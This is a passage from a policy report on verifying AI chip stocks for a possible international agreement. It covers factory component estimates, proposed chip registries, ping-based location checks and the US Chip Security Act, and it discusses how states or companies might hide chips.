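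Chip sales cannot exceed what the factories are able to make. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) follows three inputs to an AI chip, each of which comes from very few companies:

- Logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, cutting dozens from each wafer.
- High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data to the logic die quickly enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it.
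- Advanced packaging, which joins the logic and memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring. TSMC does nearly all of this too, with a process called CoWoS.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the component estimates converts chip sales into the parts they would have required. For packaging, the calculation is

packaging wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × share that survive).

If a wafer holds 16 packages and 95% are usable, making a million chips takes about 66,000 wafers. Since factories use the parts before the chip is sold, the researchers date this demand eight weeks before the sale for packaging and memory, and ten weeks before it for logic. They compare the demand with total supply, which they estimate from TSMC's revenue, reports of packaging capacity and the size of the memory market.

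In 2025, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used about 90% of the world's HBM by value, 87% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity and 10% of its advanced logic capacity. Logic is the least useful of the three as a check, because phones and computers take most of the wafers. If 10% of the supply was enough for the more than 10 million H100e sold that year, another 1% could have made a further million. Estimates of the supply are not precise enough to detect that. For TSMC's most advanced wafers, estimates from Epoch AI and the research firm SemiAnalysis differ by 4% to 13%, depending on the quarter.

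Packaging and memory narrow the range, but not enough. The 13% of packaging capacity left over in 2025 was about 83,000 wafers, slightly more than Google needed for all its TPUs that year. The remaining 10% of HBM was worth about $3.5 billion, enough at $15 per gigabyte for the memory in about 800,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, or 2 million H100e. Some of these leftovers went into AI chips from other designers. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ* on components, they may also include unused capacity, suppliers' stocks and errors in the model. The *FAQ* describes the annual figures as more reliable than the quarterly ones, which depend more on assumptions about timing.

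The check is also not fully independent of the sales count, because the estimate of parts used starts from that count. It can reveal a count that is too high, since the chips would need more parts than the factories produced. If the count is too low, the only sign is a larger number of leftover parts, which has several innocent explanations.

A large enough leftover can still be informative. In the last quarter of 2024, the share of HBM that the four designers did not use rose to 36% of supply, worth about $2.65 billion, then fell to 15% in the next quarter. US restrictions on selling HBM to China had taken effect at the end of December, and press reports described Chinese companies stockpiling it beforehand. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung had sent 7 million stacks of memory to China in December alone. Huawei's Ascend 910B, a Chinese AI chip, uses four stacks, so this was enough for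 1.75 million of them. The memory figures were therefore enough to detect a real stockpile, but identifying its owners took other reports, and the figures could not be used to count the chips those owners went on to make.

### Chips the public count misses

A company that cannot buy openly from a factory may use proxy fabrication, in which another firm places the order and conceals the real customer. The factory's wafer total would still be correct, but the order would appear under the wrong name, among the 90% of advanced logic that goes to products other than AI chips. If the buyer then packages the dies elsewhere with stockpiled memory, the chips will not appear in the AI chip designers' accounts.

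*Chinese production.* Estimates of Huawei's output differ widely. Epoch AI's best estimate for 2025 is 800,000 Ascend chips, while the US Commerce Department's figure was 200,000. If the mix of models is the same, the difference is about 400,000 H100e. Epoch AI suspects that the gap comes from logic dies Huawei used to obtain from TSMC, since the Commerce Department's figure may cover only chips made entirely within China. Chips from Cambricon, another Chinese designer, are easier to count because its annual report gives the number of units it made and sold. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the national total in two ways. One article counts the chips China has obtained through every channel, and another works out how many its AI models would need. The second method might reveal chips missing from every sales record, but only if someone is using them for work that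 outsiders can see.

Epoch AI does not track the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for their own use, or chips from smaller companies such as Cerebras and Groq. It believes that all the designs it leaves out make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing capacity, which could still be close to 2 million H100e. It believes this partly because people would be hearing more about any other company that had reached AMD's scale. That is a good argument for companies trying to attract customers and investors, but it is weaker for a government programme, which doesn't need either. The count also excludes gaming GPUs, which can do small-scale AI work.

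*Unsold stock.* A count based on revenue leaves out unsold chips. Nvidia reportedly held about 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025, probably intended for China. Earlier that year, the US had blocked sales of the H20, a slower chip designed for the Chinese market, and Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of stock. Epoch AI divided this amount by the cost of making an H20 and got 600,000 to 700,000 chips, which matches independent reports. An H20 has about 15% of an H100's 8-bit speed, so the two stocks total roughly 800,000 H100e. Together with the untracked designs, these unsold chips could add nearly 3 million H100e to the count of 20 million.

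### What factory records would add

Nvidia knows how many chips it has sold, and TSMC knows how many it has packaged. A verifier with access to their records could replace most of Epoch AI's estimates with counts.

| What the verifier needs to know | What an outsider can use | What factory records could show |
|---|---|---|
| Chips produced | Revenue and estimated prices | Units that passed the final test |
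| Chips spoiled in production | Estimated failure rates | Scrap records, which inspectors can compare with the scrap |
| Unsold stock | The value of stock in company accounts | The number of chips in each warehouse |
| The customer behind an order | Company statements and press reports | The name on the order and the chip's design |
| Chips made before access began | Past sales estimates | Old production records, if they survive and are honest |

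Koopmanschap and Barten propose following every new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to its installation in a monitored data center. Any factory where this is impossible would have to stop production. They expect the plan to work at present because there are few suppliers and a secret factory could not yet make frontier AI chips.

Inspectors would check that the quantities agree at each stage. The number of dies that enter packaging must equal the number in finished chips, in scrap and still on the production line. The memory makers' delivery records must also match what the packaging plant received, so several companies in different countries would have to coordinate their lies to produce a false total.

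An obvious way to cheat is to report working chips as scrap. In the earlier example, 66,000 wafers produced a million good chips at a survival rate of 95%. If the plant reported 90%, it could divert more than 50,000 working chips while its records still balanced. Inspectors would therefore have to count the failed packages and watch their destruction. Epoch AI could not detect the false rate, because it has to estimate failure rates from public information.

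Proxy orders would also be harder to conceal. A manufacturer needs the full layout of any chip it makes, so specialists could compare the layout in a suspicious order with those of known AI chips, regardless of who placed the order. But they would need access to all of the factory's advanced orders, and Apple and other customers with no connection to AI would probably object to specialists examining their designs.

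All of this depends on the governments that host the factories. Access in Taiwan and South Korea would cover most of the world's production, but Chinese factories would need their own inspectors. Factory inspections also cannot correct the count of chips made before the inspections began. If inspections had started at the end of 2025 and worked perfectly, a 5% error in the existing stock would still have left 1 million H100e in doubt. That uncertainty would shrink as a share of the total as more chips were made, but the chips in doubt could keep working for years, since Epoch AI estimates that an AI chip typically lasts three to six years.

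## Keeping a registry of who owns and uses each chip

A production count may show that 200,000 chips are missing, but not which ones or who had them last. To find that out, the verifier needs a chip registry, which records each AI chip's owner and location and is updated whenever someone sells, moves or scraps a chip. An article in the magazine Asterisk notes that similar records exist for cars, company shares and nuclear material, and argues that tracking objects is not technically difficult when very few companies make them. That is true of the database, but getting honest reports year after year from everyone who handles a chip is much harder.

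### What an entry contains

An entry needs enough detail for an inspector to go to a building, find a particular chip and confirm that it is the right one.

| Field | Invented example | What the verifier uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Serial number and public key | Telling the chip apart from others of the same model |
| Model | H100 | Converting the entry into H100e |
| Owner | A leasing firm, and the cloud company that controls it | Knowing who must answer for the chip |
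| Site | Building, room and rack | Finding the chip |
| Status | Running, stored, in transit, under repair or scrapped | Deciding whether the chip could have done any work |
| Last check | 3 March 2027, by an inspector who tested the chip's key | Judging how far to trust the other fields |

According to Asterisk, chips already leave the factory with unique numbers that are relatively hard to remove. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that basic serial numbers would not be secure against an adversary. An owner could put a registered chip's number on a cheaper chip, show inspectors the cheaper chip and use the registered one elsewhere. A private key inside the chip, like the one that signs attestation reports, is harder to copy, and an inspector could test it against a public key held in the registry. But if a state extracted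 the private key, two chips could pass as one, and inspectors would notice only if they tested both at about the same time.

The registry also has to keep old entries instead of overwriting them. To judge a run that lasted from January to June, the verifier must know who had each chip in those months, and a chip's current owner may have bought it in July.

### From the factory to the scrapyard

Each time a chip changes hands, both sides should report it.

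| Step | Who reports | What would expose a false or missing report |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging and testing | The manufacturer opens the entry | There are fewer new entries than good chips in the factory's records |
| Server assembly | The manufacturer and the server maker | A shipment has no matching receipt |
| Sale through a reseller | The server maker and the reseller | Inspectors cannot find the reseller's stock in its warehouse |
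| Installation | The reseller and the data center | A rack holds a chip that the registry places elsewhere, or lacks one that should be there |
| Resale | The seller and the buyer | Only one of them reports, or the buyer does not exist |
| Scrapping | The owner and a witness | There is no destruction certificate, or the chip turns up later |

In Shavit's design, if a partly finished chip goes missing on its way to its final owner, whoever held it last is responsible, so every company in the chain has a reason to insist on a receipt. Without the buyer's report, a dishonest seller could keep its chips and falsely name another company as the buyer. Resellers are unlikely to unpack and switch on every server, so the registry would depend on labels and seals until the data center started up each chip and tested its key for the first time.

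Even when the seller's and buyer's reports match, the registry may not show who controls the chips. Suppose a secret buyer sets up a shell company, which buys 200 servers with eight chips each from a reseller. The reseller and the shell company both report the sale accurately, so the registry lists 1,600 chips under a company with no staff. To find the secret buyer, the registry's operator would have to demand the name of the shell company's real owner, and someone would have to visit the shell company's address.

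Shavit would test the directory's accuracy during the same random inspections that read the chips' saved hashes. Suppose an owner has 50,000 registered chips and has secretly sold 500 of them. An inspector who asks to see 230 of the registered chips, chosen at random, has a 90% chance of picking at least one that was sold. But checking chips listed in the directory won't reveal chips that have no entry. Inspectors therefore also need to pick chips from the racks and look them up in the directory, which they can do only in buildings they can enter.

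Here too, someone has to witness a chip being scrapped. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the draft treaty that exempts clusters below about 16 H100e. The treaty counts a broken chip as a working one until officials certify its destruction, and it bars owners from salvaging or reselling the chip's parts without permission. Shavit is less strict and would have the authorities investigate only if an owner lost a large number of chips.

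### Four designs compared

Two of the four main designs come from Shavit and the draft treaty. In a third, an international nonprofit would run a public register. Scher and Thiergart describe a registry under a central regulator and a separate "supply chain registry", which lists production facilities instead of chips. The factory list supports the chip list because an unlisted factory could make chips that are never registered.

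| Design | Chips covered | Who runs it | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit's directory | Specialized data-center chips, except the few that individuals buy | A consortium of governments | Verifiers, who draw their inspection samples from it |
| Nonprofit register | Chips that could do a significant part of a high-risk training run | An international nonprofit | Everyone by default, with sensitive details held back |
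| Scher and Thiergart's ownership registry | Roughly the chips that US export controls cover, which leaves out most gaming GPUs | A central regulator | The regulator and international inspectors |
| Draft treaty | All chips in clusters above 16 H100e | Member states, which report to a joint technical body | The technical body and the states that take part in checks |

The designs also differ in how quickly the register records changes. The treaty would give states 120 days to submit their first register and require an update at least every 90 days. With these updates alone, 10,000 H100s could disappear just after one update, do about 3 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% of their rated speed, and return just before the next. To limit this, the treaty would also require 14 days' notice of any transfer, so that inspectors can watch, and the technical body's approval before the move. A nonprofit without such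 powers would probably hear of a sale only afterwards, perhaps within a week.

Every design leaves some chips untracked, and a secret buyer would start with those. For a small sale, the nonprofit could record the shop's order number and then drop the chip from the register, relying on any large buyer who later acquired it to register it again. Scher and colleagues leave "loose" chips unregistered because they do not expect many to remain once states have catalogued every cluster, and they ask states only for reasonable efforts to monitor sales. This expectation is plausible while large companies buy most AI chips, but somebody who bought 16 H100e from each of 1,250 small owners would have 20,000 H100e, enough for a two-year run of 10^27 FLOP.

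A proposal for US law has a similar weakness. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say* (2025) describes a plan by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist. Companies would tell the Commerce Department when more than 100 controlled items changed owner or location, if the change involved a foreign place or company, and the department would keep the reports in a database. The items are computers, and a common server holds eight chips, so a company could move 800 chips without a report, or 20,000 chips in 25 such moves. Basing reports on each buyer's running total, instead of the size of each transfer, would make this harder.

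### National and international registries

A national agency can fine a company that reports falsely, search its premises and compare its registry entries with tax and customs records. Once a chip is abroad, the agency depends on the exporter or a foreign government for information. An international body could track chips across borders but would have little power over companies, so it would need states to collect the data and pass it on, as they do for the IAEA. Shavit also concludes that no single verifier could monitor the supply chain.

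Most registry entries would begin in Taiwan, which is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan still admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States, and they suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

Trade secrets are easier to protect in a national registry. Competitors could use a list of a developer's chips to see how much computing it had and when it was expanding, and companies are more likely to trust their own government with that information than a body with foreign staff. As a compromise, each state could send the international body a hash of every entry and reveal only the entries that inspectors drew at random, similar to the method for training transcripts. The state could still leave chips out, and other countries would find it harder to compare the hidden entries with their own export records.

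Comparing the registry with records outside the state's control is important because a state may collude with its own companies. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country could deliberately undermine its own count. If the companies and the registrar tell the same lie, the registry's entries will agree, and only outside records can contradict them. Suppose a state hides 50,000 chips that it bought openly from abroad. Exporters' records will show 50,000 more chips arriving than the state has registered, and the state will have to explain the difference. It could claim to have scrapped them, which is a good reason to require foreign witnesses when chips are scrapped. This method fails for chips made inside the country, such as Huawei's in China, because no exporter has a record of them. The verifier would then have to rely on inspectors in the factories. Smuggled chips would also be missing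 from the records of exports to that country, although the manufacturer's records would show who first bought them.

### What the law required by December 2026

No country is known to run a full registry of AI chips. Scher and Thiergart knew of no central tracking in 2024, and in 2026 the US Congress was still considering whether to authorize a record of exported chips.

The closest thing to such a registry in US law is the paperwork for export licenses. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review, from 15 January 2026, of applications to export chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 to China. To qualify, an exporter must describe the receiving site's physical security and the buyer's procedures for checking its own customers. The exporter must also list any intended cloud customers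 that are located or headquartered in China, Macau or six other countries, or whose ultimate parent company is.

These files would help a verifier, but they differ from a registry in several ways. The exporter certifies models, quantities and performance, and an independent laboratory may test a sample from each batch instead of every chip. The list of cloud customers covers only those the exporter expects at the time. A later resale within China would need a new license, which the government would normally refuse, so the sales a verifier most needs to know about are the least likely to be recorded. The rule also doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States.

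The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), a bill before Congress that mainly concerns location checks, could lead to something closer to a registry. As introduced, it would let the Commerce Department record each exported chip's location and current end-user, and would require license holders to supply this information on request. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a proposal to add similar rules to the annual defence bill, would extend that duty to designers, distributors and others in the supply chain, but would exempt chips inside the United States. Both texts would allow the department to keep the record but not require it to. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that Congress should make the record compulsory because it could later help to verify a treaty. In early December, a senator was still urging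 colleagues to pass the defence bill's export-control measures, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026).

### Enrolling chips already sold

A registry that began on 1 January 2027 and recorded every new chip would still miss roughly 45 million H100e sold earlier. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year and no old chips wore out, these unregistered chips would make up about 42% of the world's total at the end of 2027 and 17% a year later. In 2023, when companies had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, Shavit expected older chips to matter less as better ones appeared, but warned that they would set a minimum size for the training runs a verifier could detect.

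Owners of old chips would therefore have to enrol them. The manufacturer's sales records are a natural starting point, since they should name the first buyer of each chip. The registry's operator could ask that buyer where the chip is now or who bought it, and continue down the chain. Here is an invented example for one model of chip:

| | Chips |
|---|---|
| Sold, according to the manufacturer | 1,000,000 |
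| Enrolled by their owners | 930,000 |
| Destroyed, with a certificate | 20,000 |
| Traced to small buyers who had not enrolled | 35,000 |
| Last sold to resellers that have since closed | 15,000 |

The last row lists the serial numbers of chips for the authorities to pursue. If these chips were H100s, they could do almost 2 × 10^26 FLOP in a year at 40% of their rated speed. Without the manufacturer's cooperation, the registry's operator would know only about the 930,000 chips that owners had reported voluntarily, and couldn't tell that others were missing.

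Scher and colleagues list other ways to find old chips. Governments could require reporting, examine distributors' finances, interview technicians who specialize in building data centers and encourage whistleblowers. States could also set earlier deadlines for larger sites, for example 10 days for data centers with more than 100,000 H100e and another 30 days for those with more than 10,000. Inspectors could then begin with the sites that are easiest to find, but a dishonest state would have more time to break up smaller clusters and hide them.

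Compulsory enrolment would work best on large companies with published accounts and a reputation to protect. Anyone who enrolled smuggled chips would be confessing to a crime, so a government might have to offer an amnesty. Even with 95% enrolment, about 2.25 million H100e would stay outside the registry, enough for some 110 two-year runs of 10^27 FLOP each. Owners with something to hide would be the least likely to enrol, so they would hold a disproportionate share of the old chips left out.

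### Tying rented chips to a training run

A complete list of owners would still not show who used the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing from companies such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google rents out much of its own computing or uses it for other purposes, so that share is unavailable to its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. A verifier who searched a registry for chips owned by OpenAI would find few of the chips OpenAI trains on, and a search for Google's would return many that its competitors use.

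The registry therefore needs rental records that give the customer, the identity of each chip and the dates. A verifier could use them as follows:

1. Take the identities of the chips from the run's attestation reports.
2. Look up the owner and site of each chip in the registry.
3. Ask the owner to confirm that the developer was renting those chips at the time.
4. Ask every other cloud company which chips the same developer was renting from it.

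The fourth step is the most useful for finding unattested chips. Suppose a developer has attested 20,000 chips for a run, but the records show that it was renting 60,000 from three companies. The other 40,000 may have been serving customers, but the developer now has to explain how they were used.

The registry's operator would have to combine the cloud companies' billing records and decide which customers to include. At 40% of rated speed, 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 H100-hours, which a customer could get by renting 1,000 chips for a month. A rule that covered only customers with more than 1,000 chips at once would miss this customer, so counting each customer's total chip-hours over a year would be better.

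A developer could evade such a rule by renting chips through front companies. Asterisk suggests that regulators require data centers to check their customers' identities, much as banks do, and says this could be done immediately. The US export rule requires a narrow version of these checks, since whether a cloud customer must be listed depends on where it or its parent company is based. A front company based elsewhere, with no recorded parent in the countries the rule covers, would not have to be listed.

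One advantage of rental records over a company's own account of its chip use is that two parties have to agree on them. The cloud company wants payment for every hour used, and the customer does not want to pay for hours it didn't use. A developer that owns its chips can write anything in its internal log. The advantage disappears if the cloud company has invested in the developer and is willing to help it secretly, or if both answer to the same government.

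### Cost, privacy and concentration of power

Recording a chip should cost little compared with its price of $25,000 or more. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimates that filing an export license application takes about half an hour, although this cannot include all the work behind the new certificates. Inspections and customer checks would cost much more. Export Compliance Daily reports that Grunewald and Fist accept that the extra checks they want from chip sellers would probably be expensive, but argue that the industry can afford them because its revenue is growing so quickly. This argument is stronger for Nvidia than for a small cloud company, which would have many of the same duties but far less revenue.

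Very few private individuals would own enough chips to reach the treaty's registration threshold, since sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. But if the registry's operator lowered the threshold to catch chips scattered over many small sites, the registry would begin to include individuals and small research groups.

Security is a more serious problem. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that hackers could use tracking features built into chips to locate those in sensitive government and military systems. A registry can work without such features, but anyone who stole a copy would have every address. Its operator could reduce the damage by storing addresses separately from chip identities, and could publish shipments only after delivery so that thieves could not follow them. Military sites would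 probably still need special treatment. The draft treaty allows different methods for sensitive sites, including less access for foreign inspectors.

The body that runs a registry could also gain a lot of power. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would at first be the only members of the governing council, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. Since that body must approve every transfer, either country could keep chips from another for reasons unrelated to safety. Scher and colleagues would approve sales between members by default and refuse sales to non-members by default, partly to encourage countries to join. Making the registry public would help outsiders notice abuse, though a state that saw how far behind it was might respond by buying more chips.

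To check a claim about a training run, the verifier needs to know where the chips were and who was using them, but does not need a say in who may buy them. Fourteen days' notice of a transfer, without a right to refuse it, would still give inspectors time to watch it.

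## Checking that registered chips are where the registry says

A registry entry gives a chip's building, room and rack, but the verifier has only the owner's word for that address. Even a correct address may be out of date within a month, because a server with eight H100s fits in a van. Location verification is any method of checking where a chip is after its sale. Most research on it aims to stop smuggling into China, which often requires knowing only what country a chip is in. A verifier checking a training run needs to know the building, because a chip moved from a monitored data center to a secret one across town can do hidden work.

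### Five kinds of check

Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared the available methods in a 2026 report, *Tracking AI Chips*. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with Feldgoise, lists five categories: physical inspection, mail-in inspection, video inspection, inventory tools and geolocation. Geolocation can use satellites, network connections or signal timing.

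| Method | How it works | How an owner might cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | An inspector visits and examines the chip | Show a dummy server and use the real one elsewhere |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner posts the chip to an inspector | Fetch the chip from its real location and post it |
| Video inspection | The owner shows the chip on camera | Stage the scene or fake the video |
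| Inventory tools | Software in the data center reports which chips are there | Alter the reports |
| Geolocation by satellite (GPS) | A receiver works out its position from satellite signals | Broadcast false signals to the receiver |
| Geolocation by network | The verifier infers the location from the networks the chip connects to | Route the connection through another country |
| Geolocation by ping | Trusted servers time the chip's replies | Copy the chip's key to a machine at the registered address |

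CSET judged methods of locating chips by four criteria. A method must be verifiable, so that the regulator does not have to trust the owner's report. It must also be accurate enough to show that a chip has moved, secure against an owner who tries to fake the result, and repeatable, since a chip can leave the day after a check. Only physical inspection and ping-based location met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some were also hard to verify or inaccurate.

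The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that an owner can stage or fake a video. GPS works badly inside data centers, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Even a visit can fail if the inspector only looks at the hardware. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes owners passing audits with replica servers that do not work, while the real chips go elsewhere. An inspector therefore has to switch the machine on and test the key inside each chip against the registry.

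### How a ping limits the distance

In ping-based location, a trusted server called a landmark measures how long a chip takes to answer a message:

1. The landmark sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature against the public key in the registry.
4. The verifier converts the time into the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

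If the reply takes *t* milliseconds and the chip needs at least *s* milliseconds to sign, the chip can be no farther away than

d = v × (t − s) / 2,

where *v* is the speed of the signal. The division by two is there because the signal travels both ways. Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre and 300 km in air. A radio link can come close to the higher speed, so a cautious verifier uses 300.

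Suppose the registry places a chip in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and a landmark in nearby Singapore gets a reply in 3 milliseconds. Signing takes at least 1 millisecond, which leaves at most 2 for travel, or 1 each way. The chip is therefore within 200 km of the landmark if the signal went by fibre, and within 300 km even if it travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,600 km from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 18 milliseconds, so the verifier can rule it out.

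The owner can delay a reply but cannot speed it up. If the owner of the chip in Johor held the answer back for 16 milliseconds, the limit would grow from 300 km to 2,700 km, and the verifier could no longer rule out that the chip was in Shenzhen. But a chip in Shenzhen could not pass for one in Johor, because it cannot sign the random number before the number arrives, and no signal can travel there and back faster than light.

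A quick reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one shows very little, because network congestion and indirect cable routes also cause delays. To reduce the effect of these delays, the verifier should ping each chip many times and keep the shortest time. It can also use several landmarks. One in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from Singapore, would give a second circle on the map, and the chip would have to be where the two circles overlap.

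*The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), a critique of the idea by the R Street Institute, a US think tank, cites CSET's figure of 39 to 500 landmarks for a worldwide network. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that setting up the network and running it for several years would cost under $1 million.

### How a chip could pass from the wrong building

*NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports CSET's estimate that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. In fibre, a timing error of a third of a millisecond is enough to cause an error that large. A circle with a radius of 32 km covers about 3,200 square kilometres, more than four times the area of Singapore, and near a large city it could contain dozens of data centers. An owner could move 5,000 registered chips from a declared building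 to a hidden one 10 km away, and every chip would still pass the check.

This imprecision matters less for export controls, although R Street points out that smugglers could choose sites where the estimate is ambiguous, such as a town just across a border. It's a serious weakness for a claim about a training run. Pings can confirm only that the chips are still in the right region, so inspectors have to check that they're in the right building.

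An owner who extracted a chip's private key could install the key in an ordinary computer at the registered address. That computer would answer the pings while the chip worked elsewhere, at any distance. Hiding 20,000 chips this way would be slow and expensive if the owner had to open each one in a laboratory, but easy if a software flaw exposed the keys of a whole generation of chips.

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by their hardware characteristics instead of their keys. Their prototype re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests. A registry would need fingerprints that distinguish millions of chips of the same model and that an owner could not imitate with a different chip.

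An owner can also disconnect a chip. The verifier can use the registry to list the chips that don't respond to pings, but many will be offline for legitimate reasons. IAPS notes that pings reveal little about chips in shipping or storage, and these could make up a large part of a registry. By Epoch AI's estimates, a fifth or more of the capacity sold by the end of 2025 was not yet running. Inspectors would need to visit warehouses as well as data centers, and a chip that stayed "in transit" for six months would deserve particular attention.

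Finally, a ping does not show who is using the chip, so the verifier would still need the rental records.

### Pings and visits compared on cost

CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate what pings and physical inspections would cost and how many diverted chips each would detect. Pings detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario. Once the landmarks are running, another ping costs almost nothing, while another inspection requires paying for an inspector's time and travel.

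CSET's result holds in every scenario, so it does not depend on which of the tested costs and smuggling rates is correct. It could still depend on what counts as a diverted chip. The study was meant to help enforce export controls, where the typical diverted chip has gone to another country. Pings would not detect a move of 10 km, however much a verifier spent on them, so a verifier worried about local moves should spend more on visits than CSET's comparison suggests.

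CSET recommends pings as the main method, plus a small number of physical inspections. Inspectors would use the pings to decide where to start. Feldgoise told Tavenner that location checks make smuggling more expensive, because smugglers must spend money to evade them, but that nobody can know how much smuggling this would deter.

### Which existing chips an update could cover

Many chips already in use could answer pings without new hardware. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that Nvidia's chips have the hardware to communicate with landmarks, so the company would only need to issue new firmware, the built-in software a chip loads at start-up.

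CSET considered three places to put the signing step. Ordinary software is the cheapest and least secure. Dedicated hardware is the most secure but would cover only future chips. CSET recommends a compromise, firmware that uses the chip's secure enclave. The enclave holds the attestation keys, and the rest of the machine cannot tamper with it. Not every chip under US export controls has an enclave.

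| Chips | What an update could do |
|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell and Vera Rubin | Add pings; Nvidia's own tracking tool already supports signed reports on these |
| Nvidia Hopper, such as the H100 | Probably add pings through firmware, using the existing enclave |
| Nvidia A100 and older | Add only signing in ordinary software, which an owner could alter more easily |
| Other companies' chips | Depends on the design, and on each company writing its own update |

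The Hopper row matters a lot because Nvidia had shipped about 4 million Hopper chips by October 2025. *The Chip Security Act*, by CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, cites prototypes on H100s that are accurate to about 50 miles (80 km). That would usually be enough to detect a chip in the wrong country. However, Nvidia's tracking tool relies on signed reports, which, according to Voltgrid News, Nvidia supports only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

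Large cloud companies would probably install the firmware update if Nvidia or the law required it, but the owner of a smuggled H100 could keep the old firmware and not respond to location checks. The update would still help, because every honest owner who installed it would shorten the list of unresponsive chips that inspectors had to investigate.

R Street objects that giving the enclave a path to the network would weaken the part of the chip meant to protect customers' data, and that the landmarks would be a new target for hackers. The first risk depends on the design. Remote attestation already sends a chip a random number and gets back a signed answer, and a timed ping could use the same route. New firmware can introduce new flaws, so outside experts should test it before millions of chips depend on it. An attack that slowed or blocked the landmarks would make chips look farther away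 or unresponsive, which would waste inspectors' time and give cheats an excuse, but it would not make a distant chip look close. Taking control of a landmark would be worse, because the attacker could report any response time.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's position

No US law yet requires any of this. Eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 (Reuters, 2025), and it was cleared for a full House vote in March 2026. On 3 December 2026 the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measure now has a good chance of becoming law.

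According to Faisal, the act would require the Commerce Department to make companies either track the location of exported AI chips or monitor inventories of them. Allowing inventory monitoring is a weakness, since inventory tools failed CSET's security test. CSET wants the department to accept only methods that pass all four tests. The act also doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States, so it would be of little use to a foreign government checking an American developer. The CAIS Action Fund quotes a clause saying that the act does not require a kill switch, so the act would not ensure that a chip in the wrong place could be switched off.

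The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November, *MIT Technology Review* reported that Nvidia had privately said the tracking was feasible. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes the article, Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

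Foster cosponsors the bill, so this account comes from one interested party, but Nvidia's own products support it. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their GPUs across data centers. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that the tool uses data from the servers and the delay in their communications to judge whether chips are at authorized sites. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would make the tool compulsory for non-US "neoclouds", companies whose main business is renting out GPUs.

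Some form of location check is therefore clearly feasible. The association's objection is more plausible if "feasible" means that the check must also defeat a well-funded government with physical access to the chips, because nobody has demonstrated a system that can.

Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs. If they were all Blackwells, they would equal about 250,000 H100e, or less than 1% of the roughly 45 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2026. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia has not said when the neoclouds must comply, which chips the rule covers or what will happen to companies that refuse.

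### How many entries to check

A verifier that cannot check every entry can check a random sample. Suppose a registry has *N* entries, *m* of them are false, and the verifier checks *k*. One check has a chance of 1 − m/N of landing on a true entry. If the registry is much larger than the sample, removing a few entries hardly changes the odds, so the chance that all *k* checks land on true entries is about (1 − m/N)^k. The chance of finding at least one false entry is therefore

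P ≈ 1 − (1 − m/N)^k.

For 95% confidence, (1 − m/N)^k must fall to 0.05. Solving for *k* gives ln 0.05 / ln(1 − m/N), which is close to 3 divided by the share of false entries. Here are the results for an invented registry of 20 million H100s:

| Share of false entries | Chips not where they should be | Checks for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200,000 | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 20,000 | About 3,000 |
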